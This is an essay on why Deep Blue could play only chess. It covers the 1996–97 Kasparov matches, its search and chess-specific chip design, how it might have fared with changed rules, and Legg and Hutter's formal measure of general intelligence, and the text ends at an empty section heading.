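# Why Deep Blue could only play chess: how machine intelligence depends on the domain it was adapted to

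## Deep Blue, Kasparov and the question of scope

Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s, was the first machine to beat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time limits. The champion was Garry Kasparov, who had held the title since 1985. They played two six-game matches. In February 1996, in Philadelphia, Deep Blue won the first game, but Kasparov won the match 4–2. *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the project, lists the improvements its engineers then made: better endgame databases, a stronger rule for scoring positions and more grandmasters as advisers. In May 1997, in New York, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, the next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3.5–2.5. By then it was examining about 200 million positions a second.

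Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, pointed out in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* (2017) that IBM's scientists had spent years on the machine and all it could do was play chess. Kasparov, on the evening he lost, could still talk to reporters, find his way out of the building and order dinner. According to the entry on general intelligence at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Kasparov was the more intelligent of the two because he would have won in almost any relevant domain other than chess. Those other contests are hypothetical, and "won" is a slightly odd word for them, because Deep Blue had no way even to attempt a task such as cooking dinner.

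Deep Blue's competence was narrower than most spectators realised. It chose the moves, but its human team had to judge whether a draw was worth taking against a particular opponent at a particular stage of a match. *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan's interview with Campbell and his colleagues, describes one such case in the fifth game of 1996. Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. The program never accepted draws, so the decision fell to the team, who refused, and Kasparov went on to win.

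### How people read the result

In 1996, Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told his introductory class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans at chess. A year later he had to explain why he had been wrong and whether it mattered. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) considered two complaints about the machine and accepted only one.

He rejected the popular complaint that Deep Blue did not understand chess and merely searched "blindly" through millions of sequences. He argued that any mechanism looks blind once someone spells it out, including the brain, whose neurons each perform tiny, unintelligent operations. Suppose a grandmaster's insight comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right position "just occurs" to the grandmaster, who calls it intuition. If a computer did the same thing, it would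 leave a record of 10,000 laborious comparisons, and people would call it brute force.

McDermott did criticise Deep Blue for its narrowness. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up, and it could not hold a conversation about the game it had just won. If the essence of intelligence is breadth, Deep Blue had very little intelligence. He settled on calling the machine a "little bit" intelligent, since it knew a tremendous amount about "an incredibly narrow area". Elsewhere in the same essay he calls it flatly unintelligent. The two verdicts are not quite consistent, but they are close if intelligence is a matter of degree and depends mostly on breadth.

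Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Toshinori Munakata thought that most of Deep Blue's improvement between the two matches came from chess knowledge, since doubling a program's speed lets it look only a fraction of a move further ahead. All that knowledge served one small domain, and in their half of Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, they noted that the ratio of knowledge to domain size was much higher than in most AI applications of the time. Robert Levinson, who was building a chess program that learned from its own games, told Irion (1997), in *"Deep Blue" inspires deep thinking about artificial intelligence by computer scientist*, that Deep Blue did not even know it was playing chess and that it lacked "autonomy and adaptability".

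Ford and Hayes (1997), in *What's Wrong With HAL?*, thought it was misplaced to criticise Deep Blue for being narrow. They saw it as a tool with one use, and nobody criticises a cheese grater for being bad at omelettes. They still wanted to call Deep Blue intelligent, and argued that everyone would consider a dog very smart if it were the second-best chess player in the world, even if it could not hold a conversation.

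The dog is a good example, but it may support a different point from the intended one. A dog that played chess at that level would impress people because dogs have no built-in ability to play. It would have had to learn the game using faculties that evolved for other purposes, whereas Deep Blue's ability came from its engineers. If the dog's faculties could handle chess, they could presumably handle a good deal more.

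Much of the later argument over whether chess was ever a good test depends on this difference. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, traces the test to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, in 1950. Shannon observed that most people believed chess required thinking, so if a machine played it well, they would have to either admit that machines can think or narrow the meaning of "thinking". People responded in both ways when Deep Blue won its first game in 1996. Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years, said that what Deep Blue did was thinking. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that he had once believed chess required thought but now realised that it did not.

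Hofstadter's view largely prevailed. The historian Thomas Haigh told Live Science that the change began in the 1970s, when it became clear that the techniques behind stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence. Kasparov has come to a similar view. In an interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), he puts chess among the things that are hard for people and relatively easy for machines, and a toddler's walking and grasping in the opposite category.

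All this can look like raising the standard for intelligence after a machine has met it. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, complained that AI researchers kept disowning their successes, and noted that IBM's own website answered "no" to the question in his title. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, suggests a reply that does not depend on calling chess easy. Inferring general ability from chess skill is sound for people, because no one is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would help them acquire many other skills. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its chess skill another way. On this view, the 1997 match was good evidence about who played better chess, and the mistake was to assume that the machine also had the other abilities that chess skill implies in a person.

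### Domains and what fits a system to them

A *domain* is a set of situations, rules and goals in which a system acts. Standard chess is a domain made up of the positions that can arise, the legal moves and the aim of checkmate. A system's *adaptation domain* is the one that engineers, training or evolution fitted it to. Deep Blue's was tournament chess against very strong humans, and in practice against Kasparov in particular. Kasparov's own adaptation domain is harder to define, because evolution fitted his brain to a life without chess and about 28 years of play then fitted him to the game.

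Deep Blue is the standard example of a *narrow system*, which performs well in one or a few domains and cannot act usefully outside them. *General intelligence* is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of domains, including new ones. A person who learns chess from a friend, switches to Go the next year and writes a column about both shows some general intelligence. This ability comes in degrees, and theorists have tried to define an exact measure of it. Some of them doubt that humans have as much of it as people suppose.

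*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was adapted to and those in which it is used. A program whose openings all come from grandmaster games experiences a shift when it plays a beginner who pushes pawns at random, and positions far enough from its preparation are *out-of-distribution*. *Transfer* occurs when a system uses what it learned in one domain in another, as when a chess player takes up checkers and already has the habit of asking what the opponent will do next.

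A chess position could be new to Deep Blue even though its engineers had already seen it and written a rule for it. Chollet therefore asks whether a situation is new to both the system and its developers. By that standard, much of what looks like flexibility comes from the programmers' foresight.

### How far a new domain can depart from the old one

"Outside its domain" covers everything from an odd opening to a sink full of dishes. It helps to sort departures by how much of the original domain survives:

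1. *An unfamiliar position under the same rules.* During the 1996 match Kasparov slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. By his account, in Kasparov, *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Deep Blue could not relate the new position to similar ones in its database, began calculating from scratch and failed to find a good plan. A human, he thought, would have wondered briefly what he was up to and moved on.
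2. *Changed rules or a changed starting position.* Chess960 keeps the ordinary moves but starts the back-rank pieces in one of 960 orders. A more drastic case comes from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, imagined "wide chess" on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He expected humans to play it almost as well as the normal game, because they split a board into regions and think about each in turn, while the programs of 1997 would drown in possible moves.
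3. *A changed goal.* The board and the moves stay as they were, but the player now tries to lose, or to keep a nine-year-old interested by winning only narrowly. A person needs one sentence of instruction for this. Deep Blue would have needed its programmers.
4. *A different game.* Chess offers about 40 moves in a typical position and Go up to 361, as McCarthy noted, so a program that gets by in chess by examining every move cannot do the same in Go.
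5. *A task with other inputs and actions.* This is where McDermott's chess piece belongs. Deep Blue took in moves and gave out moves, and a member of the team sat at the board to carry them out. Picking up a bishop calls for something like an eye and a hand.

We cannot be certain from the order how far performance will fall. McCarthy's wide board keeps nearly everything about chess but, if he was right, would still have ruined the play of the programs of his day. Checkers is a different game, yet machines had mastered it by 1996 with much the same kind of search. Only experiments can settle how steeply competence drops along the scale and whether it drops smoothly. Kasparov's account of the opening is one player's interpretation of one game, and McCarthy did not test his prediction about wide chess.

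### The machine and the method that made it

When people argue about Deep Blue's narrowness, often some are considering whether the finished system works in a new domain, while others are considering whether the method that produced it can be applied there.

The finished Deep Blue could only play chess. Whether its method worked elsewhere depends on what one counts as the method. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the team, told Horgan that chess was one of several activities in a larger study of parallel processing, the use of many processors at once on a single problem. IBM says that Deep Blue's architecture was later widely used in financial modelling, and that computers it inspired helped with data mining and drug development. IBM had every reason to say so, but the claim is believable if it refers only to a way of organising a very large computation. Somebody still had to write a new program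 for each new use, because the chess-specific parts did not transfer.

Chollet is harsher, writing that researchers had learned how to build a chess-playing machine, but that neither this knowledge nor the machine extended beyond similar board games. He and IBM can both be right, because he is talking about what the project taught about intelligence, while IBM is talking about computer engineering.

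McCarthy argued more specifically that competition had narrowed the method over time. Early chess programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, and one Soviet program rejected a move if it resembled one that had failed in a parallel position. Humans do both everywhere, not just in chess. Programmers largely dropped these techniques because raw speed won more games, though McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search. He compared the result to what would have happened if geneticists had spent their efforts since 1910 on breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

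Ideas from computer chess could be useful in other domains, but a person had to transfer them. *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (DeCoste, 1997) describes an example from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where DeCoste was working on software to monitor spacecraft such as the Space Shuttle. A chess search technique called B* assigns each position an optimistic and a pessimistic value instead of a single score. This gave DeCoste the idea of learning a high and a low limit for each sensor from past data.

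During the 1996 match, Kasparov worked out the machine's priorities and changed his play to suit. He thought this might have been his biggest advantage, since the computer could not do the same to him. Campbell told Horgan that the team was free to patch the program between games, but held back mainly because they had no time to test the changes. Over the next fifteen months they patched a great deal. The program itself was fixed on any given day, but together with its engineers it formed an adaptable system, which turned a 4–2 defeat into a victory. Kasparov did both the playing and the learning himself, so people don't think to ask about the two separately in his case.

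Barney Pell, at Cambridge, observed that humans do most of the game analysis in computer game-playing, even when the program learns, which makes it hard to tell how general any approach is. His *METAGAME* proposes a contest in which a generator invents new games within a known class and the competing programs receive only the rules. Each program must then adapt to the new game without help from its engineers.

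## What Deep Blue's design shows

Pell's complaint that people do most of the analysis for game-playing programs is easy to check for Deep Blue because its builders published its design. Hsu (1999), who designed the chess chips, described them circuit by circuit, and *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) described the whole machine that won in 1997. Readers can use these accounts to consider which parts would be useful outside chess.

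### How it chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by *game-tree search*, in which a program looks ahead through its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on. One move by one player is a *ply*. If a program could follow every line to the end of the game, it could score each win as +1, each draw as 0 and each loss as −1, and then work backwards. It would give each position the value of the best position that can follow if it is the program's turn, or the worst if it is the opponent's, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program. With this *minimax* rule, a fast enough computer would play perfect chess.

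No computer is remotely fast enough to search every line of play to the end of the game. In his article on chess programming, Shannon proposed stopping the search after a limited number of moves and applying an *evaluation function*, a rule that scores a position without looking further ahead. The score usually estimates how many pawns one side is ahead, with good piece placement counting for a fraction of a pawn.

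Even a search of limited depth can involve too many positions to examine them all. With about 40 legal moves in each position, looking 12 plies ahead means 40¹² positions, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 2,600 years to examine them, and it had about three minutes per move.

*Alpha-beta pruning* removes nearly all of this work without changing the answer. Suppose a move leaves Deep Blue's queen undefended. Once the search finds a reply that takes the queen, it can skip the other 39 replies, because the move is already bad. It still has to check all of Deep Blue's answers to the capture, in case one of them wins the queen back. So at best the tree branches only at every second ply, and 12 plies need about 2 × 40⁶ positions, or 8 billion, which Deep Blue could search in 41 seconds. This assumes that the search always tries the best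 move first. Pruning saves nothing if it always tries the worst move first. Deep Blue came reasonably close to the ideal. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report that in three minutes it searched about 12 plies at full width, meaning that it skipped almost nothing that could matter to that depth.

A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position if the last move is queen takes pawn and the recapture is one ply further on. Deep Blue therefore kept searching through captures, and some checks, until the position was quiet. According to Hsu, an early measurement showed that this *quiescence search* was worth about four extra plies. It multiplied the number of positions searched by only two to four, whereas four real plies could multiply it by a thousand.

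Deep Blue split each search between ordinary processors and special chips. One of its 30 workstation processors acted as master and searched the first four plies, producing about a thousand positions. It divided these among all 30 processors, including itself, which searched four plies deeper and produced roughly a thousand times as many positions. Each processor then sent positions to its 16 chess chips. The 480 chips searched the last four plies and the captures beyond them, then returned scores for the resulting positions. The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two thirds of the depth, so it had time to be selective. Along forcing lines, where a player has few sensible replies, it searched as deep as 40 plies.

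Each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so 480 of them could in theory have examined about a billion, but they were idle much of the time. Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million, while Campbell, Hoane and Hsu give an average of 126 million for long searches. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Campbell gave a range of 100 to 200 million, depending on the type of position, which would make the famous figure of 200 million the top of the range.

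In the second game of 1997, Kasparov found one of Deep Blue's moves so hard to credit to a machine that he suggested a human might have chosen it. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, traced the move to the program's search. The search first favoured a queen move that won material, but its score fell because Kasparov would get good play in return. After about 15 minutes, Deep Blue settled on a bishop move that kept the gains without allowing him that play. Later in the game, Kasparov resigned a position he could have drawn by perpetual check. Deep Blue had also missed the draw, because it lay slightly beyond the depth of its search.

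Apart from the examples, very little of this is specific to chess. Minimax works for any game in which two players with opposite interests take turns and can see the full state of the game. Korf traces it to the game theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, and AI researchers added the evaluation function and alpha-beta in the 1950s. If Deep Blue had used only these methods, it would have been a fairly general player of board games.

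### Where the chess was

Each chip had a move generator that listed the moves for the search to examine. It was a grid of 64 cells, one for each square, that Hsu calls "effectively a silicon chessboard". Each cell stored the piece on its square, and the wires between cells followed the ways chess pieces move.

To find a capture, every cell holding one of the moving side's pieces sent signals along the lines on which that piece attacks. Signals from bishops, rooks and queens passed through empty squares. Each enemy piece that received a signal was a possible victim, and the circuit picked the most valuable one. The victim's cell then sent signals back along every line from which a piece could attack it, and the circuit picked the least valuable attacker. So the chip tried pawn takes queen before queen takes pawn. In chess, taking a valuable piece with a less valuable one is usually a sensible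 guess at the best move, and alpha-beta search examines fewer positions when it tries good moves first.

This took very little time, but it built the rules of chess into the hardware. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) describes the rules as "embedded in the wiring patterns" of the first version of the chip. Castling and en passant capture had separate circuits because they don't fit the ordinary pattern of moves. Cells on the third rank had extra circuitry for the pawn's two-square first move.

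The evaluation function was bigger still, taking up two thirds of the area of that first chip. The controller for alpha-beta search took up about 5%, and the move generator had most of the rest, so about 95% of the chip's area was specific to chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu count about 8,000 features in the 1997 evaluation function, with weights that the team set mostly by hand. A feature could be as simple as a knight on a particular square. King safety was much more elaborate. Until the king had castled, the chip calculated how safe the king would be after castling on either side and how safe it was in the centre, then combined the three numbers according to how easy castling would be.

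Deep Blue also had three stores of chess knowledge outside this machinery:

- The *opening book* held about 4,000 positions with a recommended move for each. If a position was in the book, Deep Blue played the move without searching. Korf calls this a rote table.
- A database of 700,000 grandmaster games supplied an *extended book*. It gave a bonus or penalty to moves that grandmasters had played in the same position, depending on how often they had played them, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. The bonus could be worth up to half a pawn.
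- *Endgame tables* gave the exact result of positions with very few pieces left. Small ones on the chips covered cases such as king and pawn against king.

The extended book was tested by accident in 1996, when a configuration error left Deep Blue without its opening book for the whole second game. Deep Blue still followed established theory up to move 13, after which Kasparov played a new move, and it reached a respectable position. It lost, though, and one game cannot show how much the missing opening book hurt its play.

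### Rooks on files

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu use "rooks on files" as their example of a feature. A file is a column of squares, and a rook is strongest on an open file, which has no pawns in the way. Chess books tell players to put their rooks on open files, and an obvious way to program this advice is to add a bonus when a rook stands on one.

The chip's main evaluation circuit read the board one file at a time. It recognised patterns among the pieces, looked up a value for each pattern in small memories and added the values together. The engineers could change these values through software, but not which patterns the circuit recognised.

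Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue for IBM, found a flaw in how it treated rooks, which he described to The New York Times in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997). Whenever Deep Blue could open a file for a rook by exchanging pawns, it did so too early. A strong player often waits, because the rook is already well placed and the opponent has to keep guarding against the exchange.

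To see why this happened, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rook gets 0.3 pawns for an open file and nothing for a closed one. A line in which Deep Blue exchanges at once gets the extra 0.3, but one in which it is still waiting when the search stops does not, even if the file can open at any moment. Deep Blue will therefore wait only if waiting gains more than 0.3 elsewhere. Benjamin's remedy was to award points to the rook before the file opened. If a rook on a file that can open gets 0.25, waiting has to gain only 0.05 elsewhere.

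When Deep Blue made some exchanges too early, its engineers corrected this by giving it a better value for rooks on files. A human student given the same correction might learn to be more patient in general and stop rushing other kinds of exchange. If Deep Blue also exchanged bishops too early, somebody had to notice that separately.

### Who did the adapting

Benjamin joined the project full-time in August 1996. He played many positions against the machine and filled notebooks with its weaknesses. Hoane then turned these notes into code, which he called "a problem of articulation". Campbell described a similar process to Scientific American, in which grandmasters acted as sparring partners and everyone then worked out what the weakness was and whether they could do anything about it.

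Chess knowledge is hard to articulate because strong players often cannot explain what they see. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser and one of the people behind the chess program Fritz, once showed a grandmaster a position in which both sides controlled the same number of squares. The grandmaster said that White was winning because White controlled more. When Friedel counted the squares, the grandmaster replied that some of them didn't matter. Two years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave Friedel the same answer about the same position. Friedel still did not know how to tell important squares from unimportant ones, and concluded that the knowledge was too subtle to program.

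The finished chip set a harder limit, because Campbell, Hoane and Hsu could not add new features to it. The first version took about three years to design. Benjamin arrived while Hsu was still finishing the 1997 version. Once that chip was finished, the team generally had to do without any pattern it could not detect, or approximate it with patterns the chip could detect. Hsu had included a connection for an outside circuit that could detect new features, but the team did not use it in the 1997 match.

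The team could change the weights. According to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, programmers could adjust them by hand between games on the 1997 machine, but not on the 1996 one. Hsu confirms that the team did so during the rematch. One advantage for him was that he only had to know whether a feature mattered, because others could decide later how much it mattered. His slides for a talk on the chip are titled *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*.

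Hsu wanted adjustable weights because human opponents learn. In 1984 David Levy, an international master, beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting its weaknesses, though the two were about equally strong. Kasparov did something similar in the last two games of the 1996 match. Hsu planned to include every evaluation term he could find in chess books, then add terms for every known weakness of chess computers. The books did not cover those weaknesses, because no human makes such mistakes. Hsu attributed them to a lack of common sense, because chess computers optimise exactly what their programmers specify.

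Schaeffer and Plaat thought the evaluation function had improved most between the matches, though they were judging as outsiders and from six games. Their view fits Hsu's account, in which the team could have made the machine two to four times faster with more work on the software but chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

The Deep Blue team tried to bring in methods from other fields. They hoped to use Flash, an IBM program that found similarities in genetic patterns, to match positions on the board with positions from grandmaster games. The attempt failed because nobody could define what made two positions similar, since moving one piece by one square can completely change a chess position. Gerald Tesauro, who had written a very strong backgammon program, reportedly used his neural networks to help tune the evaluation function. That may have helped a little, but Campbell recalled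 that the machine learning of the time could not do much for Deep Blue.

People, then, did nearly all the work of adapting Deep Blue to chess. Deep Blue could not even detect serious malfunctions. In February 1997, its search began counting a queen that was not on the board. The engineers traced the fault to a new chip and spent two weeks correcting the software.

### Changing one thing at a time

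As far as is known, nobody tried Deep Blue on another game before IBM retired it after the rematch, so how it would have performed can only be inferred from its published design. A circuit with 64 cells, one for each square of a chessboard, almost certainly could not have represented a larger board. Any estimate of how well Deep Blue would have played another game is a guess.

Most of Deep Blue would still have worked if the pieces on the back rank had been shuffled at the start of the game. Each cell of the move generator could hold any piece, so the chips could have generated correct moves from any starting order. The endgame tables would have been just as useful, since a rook endgame is the same wherever the rook began. But the opening book would have been useless, and the grandmaster games nearly useless.

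Castling is the difficult part of adapting Deep Blue to Chess960. The king and rook finish on their usual squares but may start from others, and the chip's castling circuit presumably handled only the usual starting squares. Only 18 of the 960 starting orders put the king and both rooks on those squares. For the rest, the programmers could have handled castling in software for the first eight plies, since the chips would search from whatever position they received. The chips' search of the last four plies would still have been wrong whenever castling mattered, and so would their evaluation of king safety.

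My guess is that Deep Blue would have played slightly worse with its back rank shuffled, but there is some reason to expect a larger drop. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* describes the opening as a difficult phase for the machine, because it evaluated positions less well while many pieces were undeveloped. Shuffling the back rank would have taken away its prepared moves in the phase where it most needed them. Kasparov tried a milder version of this in 1997 by choosing unusual openings. He still lost, although he blamed that partly on having to play against his own instincts. Researchers have since tested modern engines on shuffled positions, but those engines differ from Deep Blue in too many ways for the results to settle the question.

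In one chess variant, a player wins by losing all their pieces. The board and the way the pieces move are the same as in ordinary chess, but in the usual version captures are compulsory and the king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take. Minimax and alpha-beta would work without changes. Deep Blue's evaluation weights were adjustable, but reversing all their signs would probably not have been enough to adapt it to this game.

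That would not have worked. To check that a move was legal, the chip tested whether the opponent's king could now be captured, and if so it rejected the position. In the losing game, that position is legal. The quiescence search allowed a player to decline a capture, which the new rules forbid. Trying pawn takes queen first would often be a poor guess when the opponent wants to lose the queen, so alpha-beta would prune less. A reversed evaluation function would reward exposed kings and broken pawns, neither of which obviously helps a player run out of pieces. The engineers would have had to work out what makes a position good in the losing game, then design a new chip to evaluate positions that way.

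Deep Blue's chips could not play on a 10×10 board, a change that a person would barely need explained. The move generator has no cells for the 36 extra squares, and the evaluation circuit is built for columns of eight. The piece-placement table, which gives each piece a value on each square, has 1,024 entries, just enough for 16 piece codes on 64 squares. A board with 100 squares would need 1,600.

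The programmers could have rewritten everything in software and left the chips idle, but the search would have been much slower. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. IBM rates the system at 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. If we treat these as ordinary instructions, which is crude, the system would search fewer than 300,000 positions a second, roughly 700 times slower than with the chips. Hsu and colleagues estimated that searching one ply deeper takes about six times the speed, so the system would lose between three and four plies. A simpler evaluation function would recover some of that depth. McCarthy's wide chess would have made the chips unusable in the same way, before the number of possible moves became a problem.

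Little of Deep Blue could have been reused for checkers, even though checkers can also be played on an 8×8 board. A checkers piece captures by jumping over an opposing piece and may then jump again in the same turn, which the wiring between the move generator's cells doesn't support. The evaluation features, books and endgame tables are all specific to chess. The team's C software, which controlled the search in the upper plies, distributed positions among processors and collected their scores, could have been used for checkers with a new move generator and evaluation function. It could be reused because it contains so little knowledge of chess, but it depended on the parts that would need replacing for nearly all its moves and scores.

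Hsu expected "the skills used to create Deep Blue", which belonged to the engineers rather than the machine, to carry over to other games. He named shogi, or Japanese chess, as a prime candidate and thought that Go might remain well beyond computers in the near future.

Adding a camera and an arm to Deep Blue would not have helped it much in fetching milk from a fridge. A search needs a list of possible actions and a way to predict the result of each, and nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in a kitchen. Minimax also assumes an opponent who picks the worst outcome for the machine at every second step, which would make a robot very cautious. The general idea of looking ahead might still be useful, and so would the underlying computer, an IBM RS/6000 SP. The computer was not specific to chess and was the most widely useful part of Deep Blue. IndustryWeek reported that similar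 systems were running hundreds of scientific and commercial tasks at more than 2,800 sites, and that IBM had not developed the computer to defeat Kasparov.

### Hand-built and learned systems

Some of this brittleness came from IBM's decision to build chess into Deep Blue's chips. Friedel found that Fritz, running on a far less powerful computer, chose the same move as Deep Blue about 80% of the time within a minute or so of analysis. Fritz was software, so a programmer could have changed the size of its board without making new chips. Two systems can therefore choose mostly the same chess moves and still differ greatly in how much work it takes to adapt them to something else, a difference that can't be seen by watching them play chess.

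Extending the lesson to systems that learn is riskier. In Deep Blue, we can find the castling circuit and ask what happens when castling changes. In a trained neural network, the knowledge is spread over many numbers that no engineer chose individually, and usually nobody can point to the part that deals with castling. We may be able to tell from the network's design whether a 10×10 board will fit, but not how badly the network will play after a change that does fit, or whether the decline will be gradual.

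To adapt Deep Blue to shogi, Hsu would have had to design another chip, while the makers of a learning system can sometimes run the same training procedure on a new game, as DeepMind later did with AlphaZero. Deep Blue is therefore poor evidence about how many domains a learning method can be used in, even when a system trained with that method is as narrow as Deep Blue.

IBM's engineers could wire a feature into Deep Blue only after someone had described it explicitly. A learning system needs no such description. It might learn Euwe's important squares from examples alone, but it might also learn an accidental pattern in its training games that no engineer would have written down.

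## How theorists measure the breadth of intelligence

Several researchers have tried to define breadth of intelligence precisely enough to calculate it. Such a definition would let us measure how narrow Deep Blue was and compare it with a program that plays thirty games badly. Deep Blue scores poorly under nearly all of their definitions, but for different reasons, and these differences start to matter for systems whose abilities are less lopsided.

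### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and summarized them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this ability as a formula. They used Deep Blue as an example of a machine that lacks it, because if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player but Deep Blue would be useless.

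In their framework, an *agent*, the thing whose intelligence is being measured, takes turns with an *environment*, which is roughly a domain with a scoring system. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent keeps both if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Nobody has to explain the goal, because the agent can learn it from the rewards, so the framework also applies to agents that wouldn't understand an explanation, such as dogs.

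*Universal intelligence* is the agent's expected reward in every environment, added up with more weight on the simple ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- *π* is the agent. It can be anything that chooses its next action from what has happened so far, including a person pushing buttons.
- *μ* is one environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and that pays a total reward of at most 1.
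- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on an agreed computer, the *reference machine*. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost always have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will produce them.
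- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- *Υ(π)*, upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58, which would be marked wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar environment likewise has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and with these weights it scores higher, on average, if it tries simple guesses first.

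An environment can be very complex, in the sense used here, and still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue has a very high V in chess, but chess gets a small weight and Deep Blue's V is low everywhere else. If the shortest program for chess, including an opponent, were 1,000 bits long, the weight of chess would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, and perfect play would add no more than that to the total score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation. The learner takes the best action in its table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would pick up simple regularities that Deep Blue would miss. Giving it a longer memory or letting it plan two steps ahead raises its score further. The highest possible score belongs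 to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and that no real computer could run.

Kasparov's chess also adds almost nothing to his score. His score would depend mostly on how he did in very simple environments, many unlike anything people deal with. Legg and Hutter said they didn't know how well a human would do. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might not be far behind. So we can't conclude from the formula alone that Kasparov would rank near the top, even though it puts Deep Blue near the bottom.

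### A toy calculation

Suppose there are only four environments, with complexities of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, and the most complex is chess. A specialist gets the full reward in chess and 0.1 in each of the others. A generalist gets 0.6 in each of the four.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
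| C | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.075 | 0.281 |

The generalist's score is almost four times as high. This toy example shows what the weights do, although its rewards are made up, the real sum has infinitely many terms, and no interesting domain can be described in five bits.

With equal weights, the generalist still scores higher, 0.6 to 0.325. The ranking reverses only when chess has more than five ninths of the total weight, and in the table it has one fifteenth.

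One way to give it that much is to change the reference machine by adding a shortcut to the old one. On the new machine, a program consisting of a single 0 produces chess, and if a program starts with 1, the machine runs the rest as the old machine would. Chess now has a complexity of 1, and the other three environments each need one extra bit, so their complexities are 3, 4 and 5. The specialist's total is now 0.522 and the generalist's is 0.431, so the specialist counts as the more intelligent of the two, although neither agent has changed.

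Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any reference machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing the machine can alter complexities only by a limited number of bits. But even a few bits can matter, since the shortcut saved chess only four and multiplied its weight by 16. Their better reply is that the reference machine should be simple, and one with chess built in isn't. They found that natural choices of machine made little difference to how their simple agents ranked, and expected the same for highly intelligent ones. They concede that nobody has found an elegant way to identify a single simplest machine. Their reply still seems good enough for Deep Blue, because the only obvious way to give it a high score is to build chess into the reference machine.

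A second problem is that K is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ for Deep Blue or any other agent. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians still test for randomness by looking for many of them. Similarly, a practical test of intelligence could test an agent in a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time.

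José Hernández-Orallo had already used a measure of this kind in his C-Test, in which people continue sequences of known complexity. For example, a sequence that begins *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is *m*. The test produced intuitively reasonable results when people took it, but it covers only prediction, and a good deal of intelligence is used in acting.

Some critics don't accept Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the formula as a conscientious attempt at a definition but rejects this justification. The weights also raise a practical concern. Hospitals, kitchens and courtrooms take a great many bits to describe, so an agent's performance in them barely affects its score.

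### Optimisation and what it costs

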